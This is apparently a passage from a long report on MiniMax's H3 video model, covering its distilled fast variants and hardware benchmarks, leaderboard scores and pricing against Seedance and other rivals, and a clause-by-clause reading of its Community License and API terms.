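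Repeated passes through the main network took almost all of the 113 seconds in the B300 test. Simply running H3 with four passes instead of 49 usually produces a poor clip, because each pass must then take a longer step, and the direction the network predicts at each noise level is accurate only for a short distance.

Distillation trains a copy of the network, the student, to make long jumps. FastVideo, the project behind FastH3, used a method called DMD2 and trained on prompts alone, without real video. In outline, training repeats four steps:

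1. The student generates a clip in a few jumps, starting each jump from its own previous result. It therefore learns to cope with its own errors.
2. The training program adds noise to the clip and asks the original H3 how to remove it.
3. It asks the same of a second network, trained only on the student's clips.
4. The difference between the two answers indicates how the student's clips depart from H3's, and the program adjusts the student to reduce it.

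The student only has to produce clips that H3 could plausibly have made, and they don't have to match what H3 would have made from the same noise.

FastH3 also comes in a sparse-attention version. Like SubBlock, the method LMSYS tested, it works in blocks of 64 tokens, and at its standard setting each block draws on only about a tenth of the others. FastVideo trained the student with this restriction so the network could adapt to it, whereas SubBlock removes blocks from a network not trained for it.

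In vLLM's tests on eight B300 chips, a 15-second clip took 14.2 seconds to generate with four passes and full attention. Keeping the four passes but switching to sparse attention cut that to 10.8 seconds, about 1.3 times as fast. vLLM measured one request for each setup, after a warm-up.

vLLM doesn't calculate FastH3's gain over ordinary H3, because it tested them with different prompts and software versions. It did make a matched comparison for Turbo, a four-pass adapter from another group, LightX2V. Turbo made the passes 11.7 times faster, close to the 12.25 that 49 ÷ 4 would suggest. The whole job became only 6.8 times faster, because encoding, decoding and packing the file took as long as before. ComfyUI Wiki's *FastH3 Preview v1* (2026) puts FastH3's gain at up to 14-fold on a single Nvidia Blackwell chip.

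FastH3 makes only four passes, so the remaining stages take up a larger share of the time, about a third for a ten-second clip. This gives some support to a complaint on the model's Hugging Face page, in *This is currently the best open‑source video model*, that the video autoencoder causes a bottleneck. For ordinary H3 on four B300s, decoding took only 2.4 of 87 seconds.

FastH3 delivers a 15-second clip in 10.8 seconds. vLLM calls this "real-time" because the clip takes less time to generate than to play, but the viewer can't start watching until the whole file arrives.

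It is still unclear how much quality FastH3 loses compared with ordinary H3. vLLM had not completed a matched comparison when it published its results, and did not claim that the two were equal. MiniMax says an optional eight-pass adapter in ComfyUI can make motion and sound worse. The first FastH3 worked only from text, but a later version, FastH3 Omni, accepts a reference image and uses eight passes. vLLM gives instructions for running it on a single gaming card, but has not tested those setups.

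Another approach keeps the original network but skips some of its calculations. Cache-DiT checks how much the first layer's result has changed since an earlier pass. If the change is small, it reuses the stored result for the remaining layers. LMSYS combined this with SubBlock and reported a speedup of up to 6.24 times over Diffusers, a slower program. The speedup over SGLang's own full calculation was about 3.3 times. The average SSIM (structural similarity) score was 0.78 for ten-second clips generated from text.

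These projects cover part of what MiniMax held back. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Turbo-SLA* (2026) describes another project, a LightX2V adapter that combines four passes with 85% sparse attention. MiniMax's own code could still be better because H3's training included MiniMax's version of sparse attention, but outsiders can't test this until the company releases the code.

### Chips from China and elsewhere

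Caijing's *MiniMax H3正式开源，华为昇腾、AMD、HuggingFace、ComfyUI等芯片厂商、开发社区Day 0适配* (2026) names the Chinese chipmakers that supported H3 on August 3: Huawei (Ascend), Moore Threads, MetaX, Hygon, Kunlunxin, Iluvatar CoreX and Biren. Same-day support from so many chipmakers suggests that they had the model before its public release, but "support" may mean only that the model runs on their chips.

In published tests, eight Ascend chips took 55 seconds to generate a five-second clip and four took 104 seconds, both with Cache-DiT. LMSYS generated a clip of the same length in 28 seconds on eight Nvidia H200s, with a conservative Cache-DiT setting. The tests aren't matched, but they suggest that the eight-chip Ascend system runs at roughly half the speed of the H200s, which is usable for production.

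vLLM's instructions for running H3 on a single Ascend 950PR include reducing the main network to eight-bit precision and replacing the attention software, because several fast versions of that software work only on Nvidia chips.

### Training H3 on new material

MiniMax released the complete main network, including the AdaLN branches that most users remove, so that developers could train it further. The company's guide points to a third-party recipe for training a LoRA, a small file of adjustments used alongside the original weights. The recipe uses eight H200 GPUs and a sample set of 254 clips. Three rounds of training took 66 minutes, and ten took just under three hours.

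The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate of 0.00003 worked best. At 0.00001 the model barely changed, at 0.0001 the frames visibly deteriorated, and at 0.0003 the model collapsed. The recipe trains only the visuals, not the audio, so teaching H3 a particular voice or style of music requires another method.

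## How H3 compares with Seedance and other rivals

Early coverage of H3 claimed that it was among the best video models in the world and cost a fraction of what its rivals charged. The evidence for its quality comes mostly from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings. Prices are difficult to compare directly because the models aren't all available at the same resolutions.

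### How blind votes become a score

On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, voters compare two clips that different models made from the same text prompt and pick the one they prefer, without knowing which model made which. Separate boards rank models that animate a picture and models that edit existing footage.

The votes go into an Elo score, a type of rating developed for chess. If model A has the score *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, the share of votes A should win against B is

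1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) / 400)).

Only the gap between the scores matters:

| Gap in points | Expected share for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, a guide on a vendor's blog, advises customers to treat models within 30 to 50 points of each other as essentially tied. That is sensible advice for choosing a model, though Artificial Analysis can detect smaller differences with thousands of votes.

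A vote also doesn't record why the voter preferred one clip. H3 could win because its picture is sharper, its speech sounds more natural, or the other clip contains one ugly mistake.

### H3's scores in early August

On launch day, the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone (雷峰网) reported in *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源* that H3 ranked first on the video editing leaderboard with 1,130 points, ahead of Google's Gemini Omni and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. The Decoder reported that H3 ranked second in text-to-video and third in image-to-video.

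Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 vs Gemini Omni Flash* has a copy of the three boards from August 6, all for video with sound:

| Board | H3 | Closest rival for first place | Gap | Expected share of votes for H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video editing | 1,132 (first) | Gemini Omni Flash, 1,123 | +9 | 51.3% |
| Text-to-video | 1,238 (second) | Gemini Omni Flash, 1,243 | −5 | 49.3% |
| Image-to-video | 1,189 (third) | Seedance 2.0, 1,197 | −8 | 48.8% |

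"First in the world" at editing therefore meant winning about 51 votes out of 100 against Google's model. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 vs Veo 3.1* counts only eight models on the editing board, and Veo 3.1, another Google model, isn't one of them.

Atlas Cloud argues that all three gaps fall within the scores' margins of error, and concludes, "In blind voting these two models are the same model." That is fair for text-to-video, where the gap was 5 points and the margins were 7 and 9. For editing, H3 led by 9 points, and the margins were 5 and 6. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the gap is about √(5² + 6²) = 7.8 points, so H3's lead was probably real, though very small.

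The gap to older models was much larger. Veo 3.1 was 145 points behind H3 in text-to-video, so voters should prefer H3 about 70% of the time.

H3 stood out most among models with open weights. On the text-to-video board from June, before H3 arrived, the best open model was LTX-2.3 Fast from Lightricks with 976 points, while the leading closed models had 1,211. With that gap, LTX-2.3 Fast would win about one vote in five against them. Two months later, H3 was almost level with the best closed models. Its lead over other open models was still wide on August 24, when Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* put H3 at 1,185 and the next open model, MAGI-2 Preview from Sand.ai, at 1,099.

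### Which models have passed it since

H3 soon lost first place in editing. Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena* reports that Wan 3.0, which Alibaba released in August, reached 1,189 points that month. If H3 still had 1,132 points, voters would prefer Wan 3.0 to H3 about 58% of the time, a much larger lead than H3 ever had over Gemini Omni Flash.

In image-to-video with sound, H3 went the other way. It was first by late October on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, though six other models were close behind:

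| Model | Elo score | Margin of error | Listed price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1,140 | ±16 | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1,138 | ±15 | $2.55 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 | ±17 | $34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 | ±17 | $9.12 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1,127 | ±16 | $12.00 |
| MiniMax H3 Max | 1,125 | ±17 | $5.76 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 | ±18 | $22.45 |

The next model, FLUX 3, had 1,086. Artificial Analysis puts H3's possible rank anywhere from first to sixth, so the order within this group means little.

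H3's score looks lower than in August because the scale changed. The August board fixed the score of ByteDance's older Seedance 1.5 pro at 1,000 points, while the October board did the same for Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 Pro. Artificial Analysis also limited voting on the newer board to evaluators it had vetted. H3's lead over Kling 3.0 Pro grew from 114 points to 140.

The top entry is the 768p version of H3, and people can generate video at the same resolution with the downloaded weights. Their videos may not match its quality, though, because MiniMax's hosted service also rewrites the prompt with H3-Context-IR.

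Gemini Omni Flash led image-to-video without sound, with 1,368 points to H3's 1,356. H3 ranked second in text-to-video on August 6, but that ranking may no longer hold because Wan 3.0 and FLUX 3 Max have since come out.

### Which Seedance came out the same day

The obvious rival for H3 to beat was Seedance 2.0, made by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. 字母AI's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026), a hands-on article from a Chinese technology publication, reports that a week after Seedance 2.0's release, there were daily queues of more than ten hours. Neill Blomkamp, the director of *District 9*, used Seedance 2.0 to make a 13-minute short film.

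But in June, before H3 came out, Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 matched Seedance 2.0's text-to-video score of 1,211 with sound and led it by 84 points without sound. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, from DeepLearning.AI, makes the more cautious claim that Seedance 2.0 is "within top two" on two ranking sites.

ByteDance Seed's launch post for Seedance 2.5, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), is dated July 31, the day MiniMax launched H3. Some accounts of the H3 launch say that ByteDance released Seedance 2 within hours of it, but the version was 2.5. The Decoder also names Seedance 2.5 and says it came out "the same day", but its article is about the release of H3's weights, so a reader could easily take that to mean August 3.

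News reports suggest the two launches were about four hours apart. Jiemian News reported MiniMax's at 9:15 a.m. Beijing time, and 第一财经's *字节跳动发布新一代视频创作模型Seedance 2.5* (2026) reported ByteDance's at 1:33 p.m. These are publication times, so the launches may have been somewhat earlier.

ByteDance had presented Seedance 2.5 on June 23 and planned to release it in early July, according to TMTPOST's *ByteDance Volcano Engine Unveils Upgraded Seedance 2.5 AI Video Model*, so it didn't rush the model out in response to H3. DoNews' *Seedance2.5* lists a July 30 report that the launch would take place the next day. Either company could have chosen July 31 with the other in mind, but there is no evidence that either did.

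### H3 and Seedance 2.5 side by side

On July 31, customers could use Seedance 2.5 only through apps such as Jimeng and Doubao. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, opened the API on August 7 (第一财经, *火山引擎上线Seedance 2.5 API服务*, 2026). By then H3's weights had been public for four days. ByteDance has not released weights for Seedance 2.5.

| | MiniMax H3 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Apps, API and downloadable 768p model | Apps and API |
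| Longest clip in one pass | 15 seconds | 30 seconds, with further extensions |
| Resolution | 768p or 2K | 480p, 720p or 1080p |
| Reference files | Up to 12 | Up to 50: 30 images, 10 videos, 10 audio clips |
| Sound | Stereo, generated with the picture | Generated with the picture |
| Languages | 11 with stable results | More than 10 |

Length is Seedance's clearest advantage. A 30-second scene in H3 takes at least two clips, which the user has to join. 字母AI says faults tend to appear at the join, such as a slight change in the face, warm light turning cold, or a handheld camera suddenly becoming fixed. Repairing them can take longer than generating the clips. ByteDance demonstrated the longer format with a single shot of a singer leaving her dressing room, walking down a corridor, meeting her dancers and going on stage.

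The larger number of references helps with crowded scenes, since each character can have several pictures and a voice recording. Seedance 2.5 also accepts a clay render, a plain gray 3D scene that shows where the people and the camera should be. A director can use it to settle the composition cheaply before paying for the finished video.

H3 offers higher resolution than Seedance 2.5, at least for ordinary customers. Seedance 2.5 stopped at 1080p until October 24, when ByteDance introduced a 4K version and let some film and television companies try it. The 4K version makes quick drafts at 480p before producing the final video in 4K.

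### Is H3 really a third of the price?

In its launch post, MiniMax said that H3's price per second at 2K was less than a third of what "mainstream models" cost, and that its 768p price was less than half of their 720p price. It didn't name the models.

The 2K price is $0.13 per second. Open Source For You puts a 15-second 2K clip at about $1.95, the same rate as the $7.80 per minute that Artificial Analysis listed in August. The 768p price was $0.08 per second in October.

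Seedance takes a little more arithmetic because ByteDance charges by the token. According to Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing*, the number of tokens is width × height × frame rate × duration ÷ 1,024. One second at 720p is

1280 × 720 × 24 × 1 ÷ 1,024 = 21,600 tokens.

CometAPI, a reseller, lists the official international rate as $10.70 per million tokens, which puts the cost of that second at $0.231. At 1080p, one second takes 48,600 tokens and costs $0.569 at the price Artificial Analysis lists.

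The next table compares H3 at 768p with rivals at 720p, and H3 at 2K with rivals at 1080p, the closest match available. The rivals' prices are from August to October.

| Rival | Rival's resolution | Rival's price per second | H3's price per second | H3 as a share of rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 720p | $0.231 | $0.08 | 35% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 720p | $0.151 | $0.08 | 53% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 720p | $0.100 | $0.08 | 80% |
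| Seedance 2.5 | 1080p | $0.569 | $0.13 | 23% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1080p | $0.400 | $0.13 | 32.5% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1080p | $0.374 | $0.13 | 35% |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 1080p | $0.336 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Wan 2.7 | 1080p | $0.150 | $0.13 | 87% |

H3 was cheaper than every other model in the table, but whether MiniMax's claim holds depends heavily on which models count as mainstream. At 2K, H3 cost less than a third as much as Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1, and slightly more than a third as much as Seedance 2.0. It cost only slightly less than Wan 2.7. H3 compares best with Seedance 2.5, but that model's API wasn't on sale when MiniMax made the claim, so Seedance 2.0 is the fairer comparison.

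A 2K frame has 1.78 times as many pixels as a 1080p frame. Per pixel, H3 cost about a fifth as much as Seedance 2.0 or Kling 3.0 Pro, and about half as much as Wan 2.7. The lower price per pixel matters to customers who need 2K, but someone making clips for a phone screen gets little from the extra pixels.

Press reports on price often left out the resolution. Leiphone wrote that H3 cost a third as much as Seedance 2.0, which is about right if H3 runs at 2K and Seedance at 1080p. But CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives a rate of 46 yuan per million tokens and about 308,880 tokens for 15 seconds, or 0.95 yuan per second, at roughly 720p. H3's price in China was 0.8 yuan per second, so a customer satisfied with 720p would have saved only about 16% by switching to H3 at 2K.

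Open Source For You claims a much larger price gap, putting H3 at one-twelfth the price of Seedance 2.5, which it says costs 10 yuan per second. The published rates are much lower. 凤凰网科技's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 flash* (2026) implies about 1.5 yuan per second at 720p. Even at 1080p, another reseller, APIYI (2026), charged $3.37 for five seconds, or less than 5 yuan per second.

The price gap can be wider for editing, because Seedance also charges for the length of any reference video. CometAPI lists a five-second 720p Seedance clip with video input at $1.24 to $4.84. Atlas Cloud charged $0.14 per second for H3 at 2K, with or without a reference video, so five seconds cost $0.70.

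Rivals have since become cheaper. Kling 3.0 Pro's listed price halved between August and October, to $0.168 per second. In October, FLUX 3 Max, from the German company Black Forest Labs, matched H3's image-to-video score at about half the price of H3's 768p setting. ByteDance introduced Seedance 2.5 flash on November 12 at 0.99 yuan per second for 720p, and says it is twice as fast as the full model. ByteDance already had a cheaper option, Seedance 2.0 mini, before H3 came out. In June, 钛媒体's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.0 mini，API将于近期上线* reported its price as about 0.5 yuan per second at 720p.

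### What testers found

H3 did well at lettering, graphics and edits in most hands-on tests. These tests are small, and several come from companies that sell access to the model.

Leiphone gave H3 and Seedance the same prompt, in which two magicians wave their wands and smoke covers the stage. When it clears, they have swapped suit colors but kept their own gloves, and a red curtain then closes behind them and turns blue. Leiphone found that H3 got this right very often and Seedance did slightly worse, but it didn't say how many attempts it made. It also judged H3 particularly strong at film titles, animated posters and text in product interfaces, where letters have to keep their shape from frame to frame. It described another tester's clip in which H3 added glowing, hand-drawn-looking animations to live footage and matched them to the light in the scene. An editor would normally do that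 in a program such as Adobe After Effects.

Zhidongxi was more reserved. In a 15-second aerial landscape, the snowy mountains, grassland and camera movement looked natural, but a temple looked AI-generated. The outlet then asked for an advertisement combining milk tea with a video game. H3 produced six shots in a clear order and a consistent style, but the shop assistant handed the customer the same drink twice. Zhidongxi concluded that realism and the arrangement of shots could both improve.

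Atlas Cloud tested how well the models revise a video, which the editing leaderboard is supposed to measure. It generated a picture of a woman at a noodle stall on a rainy night and had H3 and Gemini Omni Flash each turn it into a ten-second video. It then asked each model to change the sign from "OPEN LATE" to "OPEN 24H" and the apron from blue to red, and to leave everything else alone.

Gemini has a separate function for editing clips. H3 has to generate the whole clip again with the original as a reference, so the tester expected the face or the camera position to drift. Both models made the changes cleanly, and the tester found no drift when stepping through H3's frames. H3 returned the clip at 2560×1440 and Gemini at 1280×720. Atlas Cloud notes that this was one easy edit, and that H3 might do worse after several rounds of changes or when an object passes behind another.

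The same test found practical differences that Elo scores don't measure. H3 accepts a voice recording as input, works in six aspect ratios and can make clips longer than ten seconds, none of which Gemini Omni Flash could do in August. Unlike H3's API, Gemini lets users set a seed, the number that fixes the random starting noise, so they can repeat a request and get the same result.

Tense, cinematic action is harder to judge from these tests, which show a magic trick, a landscape, a tea advertisement and a noodle stall. None involves a chase or a fight, and nobody moves very fast. MiniMax concedes that visual detail needs work in some scenes and that H3's current size limits several of its abilities. It plans to make the next version larger.

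## What the license allows and forbids

The Community License for the downloaded weights and the terms of service for the hosted API differ on some basic questions, such as whether an advertiser may show an H3 clip in Germany.

Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* goes through the August 5, 2026 version of the Community License by section number. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access to H3, so it benefits if the license deters readers from downloading the model. But it quotes the most important clauses and generally marks where it is interpreting them.

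The license covers the model, its software and its trained weights (section I.6). H3's text encoder, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, is a large part of the download but is licensed under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source license with no excluded countries. The encoder's license doesn't make the rest of H3 open source. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), a help page from the company behind ComfyUI, corrects the same mistake about MiniMax's music model, Music 3. Music 3's license file mentions Apache 2.0 only because MiniMax built the model on another Qwen model.

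The licensor is Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company that also contracts with customers under the subscription terms for MiniMax's paid services (MiniMax, 2025). MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* reports that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery have sued both MiniMax and Nanonoble. MiniMax cites this lawsuit as a reason for excluding the United States from the H3 license.

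### Where the permission applies

The license grants permission only in the Applicable Territory, which leaves out the four Excluded Territories listed in section I.5. These territories cover 30 countries because the EU has 27 members, so the "4 countries" in Atlas Cloud's headline is incorrect. Norway and Switzerland are not EU members, so a studio in Oslo or Zurich can use the standard license.

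The main restriction, in Section V.4, is that licensees may not "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the model outside the Applicable Territory. The ban also covers "any of their Outputs or results", meaning the clips people make with the model. Exhibit A, the license's list of prohibited uses, repeats the territorial ban as its first item.

Section V.4 covers Outputs as well as the model, so it also restricts where clips can be used. A studio in Tokyo can generate a clip and show it in Jakarta, but the standard license doesn't allow the studio to show it in New York. If the section covered only the model, the studio could sell its clips anywhere.

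### What counts as outside

As Atlas Cloud quotes it, the ban depends on where someone does something with the model or a clip, and doesn't mention nationality or residence. On that reading, an American living in Tokyo can run H3 there. A Japanese company can't run H3 on a rented server in Frankfurt, because the copying and computing take place in Germany. Atlas Cloud reaches the same conclusion about a Frankfurt server.

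MiniMax describes the restriction differently in its license Q&A. It invites "US-based persons looking to deploy MiniMax-H3" to apply for a license and does the same for people based in the other three territories. This suggests that MiniMax applies the restriction based on where the user is.

The two approaches can conflict when someone works remotely. If an engineer in Chicago runs H3 on a server in Singapore, the weights never leave the Applicable Territory, but MiniMax's description would seem to require separate authorization because the engineer is in the US. The license might lead to the same result, since the engineer arguably "uses" the model from Chicago and displays the clip on a screen there. But a court could instead decide that the use takes place where the server is.

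Websites raise a similar problem. If a studio in Tokyo posts a clip on its public site, people in all four Excluded Territories can watch it. Under a strict reading of "display", the studio could not post the clip unless it blocked those visitors. In disputes over online copyright and trademarks, courts often ask whether a site targets a local audience, but the quoted ban contains no such test.

One Hugging Face user asked MiniMax whether people in the Excluded Territories needed a formal license "just to post research outputs", and why the application form was on another company's website. MiniMax replied that the form would move to its own domain soon, but didn't answer the question about outputs. Section V.4 appears to require a license for posting them, because the ban as quoted has no exception for research or other non-commercial use.

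### Commercial use and the $20 million line

In the August 5 version, businesses in the Applicable Territory could use H3 commercially without paying. But under Section IV.1, a licensee whose commercial products and services brought in more than $20 million a year needed "a separate, prior written authorization from MiniMax", requested by email.

It isn't clear which revenue counts toward the $20 million limit. Suppose a camera maker with $25 million in yearly sales uses H3 for one short advertisement. The company needs authorization before it makes the ad if all its products count, but it is far below the limit if only products that contain H3 count. Atlas Cloud's summary of the clause favors the first reading, since it refers to the licensee's commercial products and services in general. Comfy describes the matching limit for Music 3 as a company's "aggregate yearly revenue", which also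 supports that reading, so a cautious company would count all its revenue.

In late August, it became unclear whether any commercial use was still free. Comfy announced that it had become the only official reseller of commercial licenses for H3, and told users they needed one to run the model locally for "business, client work, products, anything commercial". ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026) took this to mean that only non-commercial use remained free. Neither Comfy nor ComfyUI Wiki mentioned the $20 million limit.

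MiniMax may have changed the license during August, or Comfy may have described it too broadly. Comfy's help page, last updated on September 1, gives some support to the second explanation. It says that anyone who runs MiniMax models locally for commercial work, including the audio and music models, needs a license. Further down, it says companies below $20 million can use Music 3 commercially for free. Comfy's general rule is therefore too broad for at least Music 3, and it may be too broad for H3 as well.

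MiniMax's self-hosting guide refers to "the license revision reviewed on August 26, 2026", which still excluded the same four territories. This could mean that the license had changed since August 5, or only that someone at MiniMax checked it on August 26. The guide mentions commercial-use terms but doesn't describe them or list any changes. MiniMax had promised in its Q&A to "clearly communicate" license changes and avoid silent updates, so if it did withdraw free commercial use from small companies, it broke that promise.

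The guide warns that the license can change and that the linked text is authoritative, so a small studio that relies on free commercial use should read the current license and keep a dated copy.

### What businesses must show, pass on and build

Section IV.2 requires commercial products and services that use H3 to show the name "MiniMax H3" prominently in their user interface. This clearly applies to a video-making app, but less clearly to a studio that uses H3 to make an advertisement and delivers only the finished file. Atlas Cloud says that, in its own interpretation, the clause covers apps and websites, not individual films. This interpretation is sensible because a finished advertisement has no user interface.

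Section III.3 encourages but does not require licensees to add the notice "Powered by MiniMax H3", label clips as AI-generated, and publish a technical blog post. National law may still require an AI label.

Companies that offer H3 to other people have more to do:

- They must give a copy of the license to everyone who receives the model or uses their related products (section III.1).
- They must bind their users to the protections in section V and Exhibit A (section V.2).
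- They must build safeguards against abuse, test them and review them periodically (section V.5).
- They must give people a way to report abuse, and suspend users who repeatedly break the rules (also section V.5).

Section V contains the territorial ban, so the duty to bind users appears to include the ban. A Japanese website that runs H3 on its own servers would have to tell its customers not to show their clips in the US or Europe. That makes the standard license a poor basis for a video service with customers around the world.

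In the Q&A thread, the developer of Sulpur 2, an "uncensored" version of another open video model, LTX 2.3, asked about making an uncensored version of H3 and hosting it on a website with filters for illegal content. The license allows modified versions of H3, and the developer would own the changes under section VI.1. But filters alone would not satisfy section V.5, which also requires testing, reporting and suspensions. A website open to everyone would also attract users in the Excluded Territories.

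A studio that only makes its own videos has fewer duties. The license treats the model and its Outputs separately, so a client who receives a finished clip has not received the model. On that reading, the studio doesn't have to attach the license to the advertisements it delivers.

### The ban on improving other models

Section V.3 forbids licensees from using H3 or its Outputs to improve any other AI model. A company can't, for example, generate 100,000 H3 clips and train a competing video model on them. Read literally, the ban also covers less threatening projects, such as training a detector to recognize AI-generated video.

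An earlier license for MiniMax's language models had a narrower version of this rule, which prohibited only improving other language models. That license also granted permission worldwide and was governed by Singapore law.

Training H3 itself is different, because a LoRA adjusts H3 and doesn't improve another model. FastH3, the four-pass version, probably counts as H3 too, since it started as a copy of it. A new, smaller network that learns from H3's clips but contains none of its weights would be difficult to call a version of H3.

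The license also makes clear that clips are not "Model Derivatives", its term for modified versions of the model (section I.11). The rules for modified models therefore don't apply to an advertisement just because H3 generated it.

### Who owns the clips and who pays for a lawsuit

Under section VI.4, MiniMax "claims no rights over the Outputs you generate." Users don't have to give MiniMax a copy of a clip or a share of the revenue from it. A clip may still have no copyright owner, because countries differ on how much human creative work copyright requires.

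Users take on the legal risk along with the clips. The same section makes them entirely responsible for what they generate and how they use it. Section VII.2 provides the model "as is", with no promise that it avoids infringing other people's rights. Section VI.3 also requires users to indemnify MiniMax, so if someone sues the company over what a user did with H3, the user has to defend it and cover its losses.

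In an official H3 demonstration, according to Atlas Cloud, the request included a photograph of a shoe and named a well-known sportswear website as a style reference. H3 wasn't asked for a logo, but it drew Nike's swoosh and a legible product name. If a studio made such a clip with the downloaded model and published it, the studio would have to answer any trademark claim. It could also be in breach of the license, because Exhibit A forbids uses that infringe other people's intellectual property.

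### How the hosted API's terms differ

MiniMax's *Terms of Service* (2026) refer API customers to the separate Open Platform terms, which prevail if the two conflict. The Hailuo video service has a third set of terms.

Atlas Cloud's account of the two documents shows how far apart they are:

| | Downloaded weights | MiniMax's hosted API |
|---|---|---|
| Where customers can use it | Everywhere except the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US | Worldwide |
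| Yearly revenue limit | $20 million without separate authorization | None |
| "MiniMax H3" in the user interface | Compulsory for commercial products | No such duty |
| Safeguards against abuse | The licensee builds them | MiniMax runs them |
| Copyright claims by third parties | The user defends MiniMax | MiniMax defends the customer, with conditions |

The API terms bar customers who choose the United States as their service region from using the API for certain defense-related material or protected health data. MiniMax therefore probably expects American customers.

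MiniMax's promise to defend API customers covers patents and copyright but not trademarks or people's likenesses, so it wouldn't help with the Nike logo. To be covered, customers must report the claim promptly, give MiniMax sole control of the defense, help with it, keep up their payments and stay within the agreed use. MiniMax excludes claims that arise from the customer's own data or from combining the service with something MiniMax didn't supply, and it caps what it will pay.

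The downloaded model is better suited to confidential work than the API. API customers keep ownership of their material and their clips, but MiniMax may use both to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. An agency working on an unannounced product might prefer to keep its files on its own machines.

Users who follow MiniMax's recommended workflow for 2K output are subject to both the Community License and the API terms. They need permission under the Community License to run H3-Base locally, and the API terms cover their use of the hosted H3-Context-IR and H3-Regenerate-2K. MiniMax warns in the model card that its filters don't affect the user's duties under the Community License. It is unclear whether the territorial ban still applies to the final 2K clip, because MiniMax's servers generate it, but from an Output of the downloaded model.

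### Four cases

If a studio in Singapore renders an advertisement with the downloaded model, the Community License applies. The license permits the rendering, and under the August 5 version the studio can sell the advertisement without paying MiniMax if the studio's revenue is below $20 million. It doesn't permit the studio to show the advertisement in Berlin, because the territorial restriction in section V.4 also covers Outputs.

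Sending the file to a German client wouldn't solve the problem, because the studio would be distributing an Output in Germany. It's less clear what happens if the studio delivers the file to the client's office in Singapore and the client later takes it to Berlin. In that case, the studio has done nothing outside the Applicable Territory, and the client may never have accepted the license.

The simplest solution is to generate the advertisement through the hosted API. The studio could then show it in Berlin, even if it looked identical to the version made on the studio's own machines.

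The Community License doesn't permit a hobbyist in Texas to use H3, because the US is outside the Applicable Territory. Downloading the weights makes a copy in the US, and running the model is a further use. The hobbyist still lacks permission even if they earn nothing from H3, because the $20 million limit only matters for people in the Applicable Territory.

The publicity for H3 could easily mislead a hobbyist in one of the Excluded Territories. Comfy wrote that "anyone can download H3 and start creating", and ComfyUI Wiki said that anyone could run the weights for non-commercial purposes. Neither mentioned the exclusion. The hobbyist can apply to MiniMax for separate authorization or use the hosted service.

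**A company in Japan earns $25 million.** Japan is in the Applicable Territory, so the Community License applies if the company runs H3 itself. If the whole $25 million counts, the company needs written authorization before it uses H3 commercially. If only revenue from H3 products counts, it may not need authorization yet.

Authorization to exceed the revenue limit wouldn't necessarily lift the territorial ban. A company that plans to advertise in Los Angeles should make sure its agreement with MiniMax covers display in the US. It could also use the hosted API, which has no revenue limit.

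**A firm in London uses the hosted API.** If it buys access from MiniMax, the Open Platform terms apply and the firm can use the clips it generates in the UK and elsewhere. It doesn't need separate authorization, because it never downloads the weights. It should still check the data-use clause before uploading a client's confidential material.

If the firm buys access from another company, that company's terms apply. The firm should ask how the seller obtained H3, because a seller that runs the downloaded weights under the standard license has to pass the territorial ban on to its customers, which would make the service useless for a campaign in London. Atlas Cloud recommends recording the date, the model and the applicable terms for each clip, which would help the firm answer a client's lawyer who has read only the Community License.

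### What happens if someone breaks the license

Nanonoble could claim breach of contract, copyright infringement, or both. These claims have different requirements, and neither fits every case.

Section IX specifies Hong Kong law and Hong Kong courts, so the Singapore studio could face a contract claim there over its Berlin advertisement. Nanonoble might seek damages or an order to stop showing the advertisement. Its loss could be hard to prove, though one possible measure is the fee it would have charged for permission. A contract normally binds only the parties to it, and the German broadcaster probably never agreed to the H3 license.

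A copyright claim doesn't require a contract. Copying protected material without permission is infringement, and the Texas hobbyist has no permission to copy H3 in the US. Arguing that a download alone doesn't create a contract might defeat the contract claim, but the hobbyist would still lack permission to copy the model.

Nanonoble would still have to show that copyright protects what the hobbyist copied. Copyright usually protects human-written software, but whether it protects model weights is less certain, because an automated training process sets their values and copyright generally requires human authorship. Copyright law also differs between countries, and courts usually apply the law of the place where the copying happened, so the license's choice of Hong Kong law wouldn't settle whether American copyright protects the weights.

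A copyright claim over the Berlin advertisement looks weak. The studio copied the weights in Singapore, with permission, and showed only a clip in Germany. MiniMax claims no rights in that clip. Its best argument would be a contract claim that the studio broke a promise about where it would use the clip.

The exact wording of the license could change this analysis. A Tencent license quoted in the Hugging Face thread *License...?* has a similar ban and adds that any use outside its territory is "unlicensed and unauthorized". That wording makes it easier to argue that running the model outside the territory infringes copyright as well as breaching a contract. It gives less support to a copyright claim over clips, unless the licensor owns some right in them.

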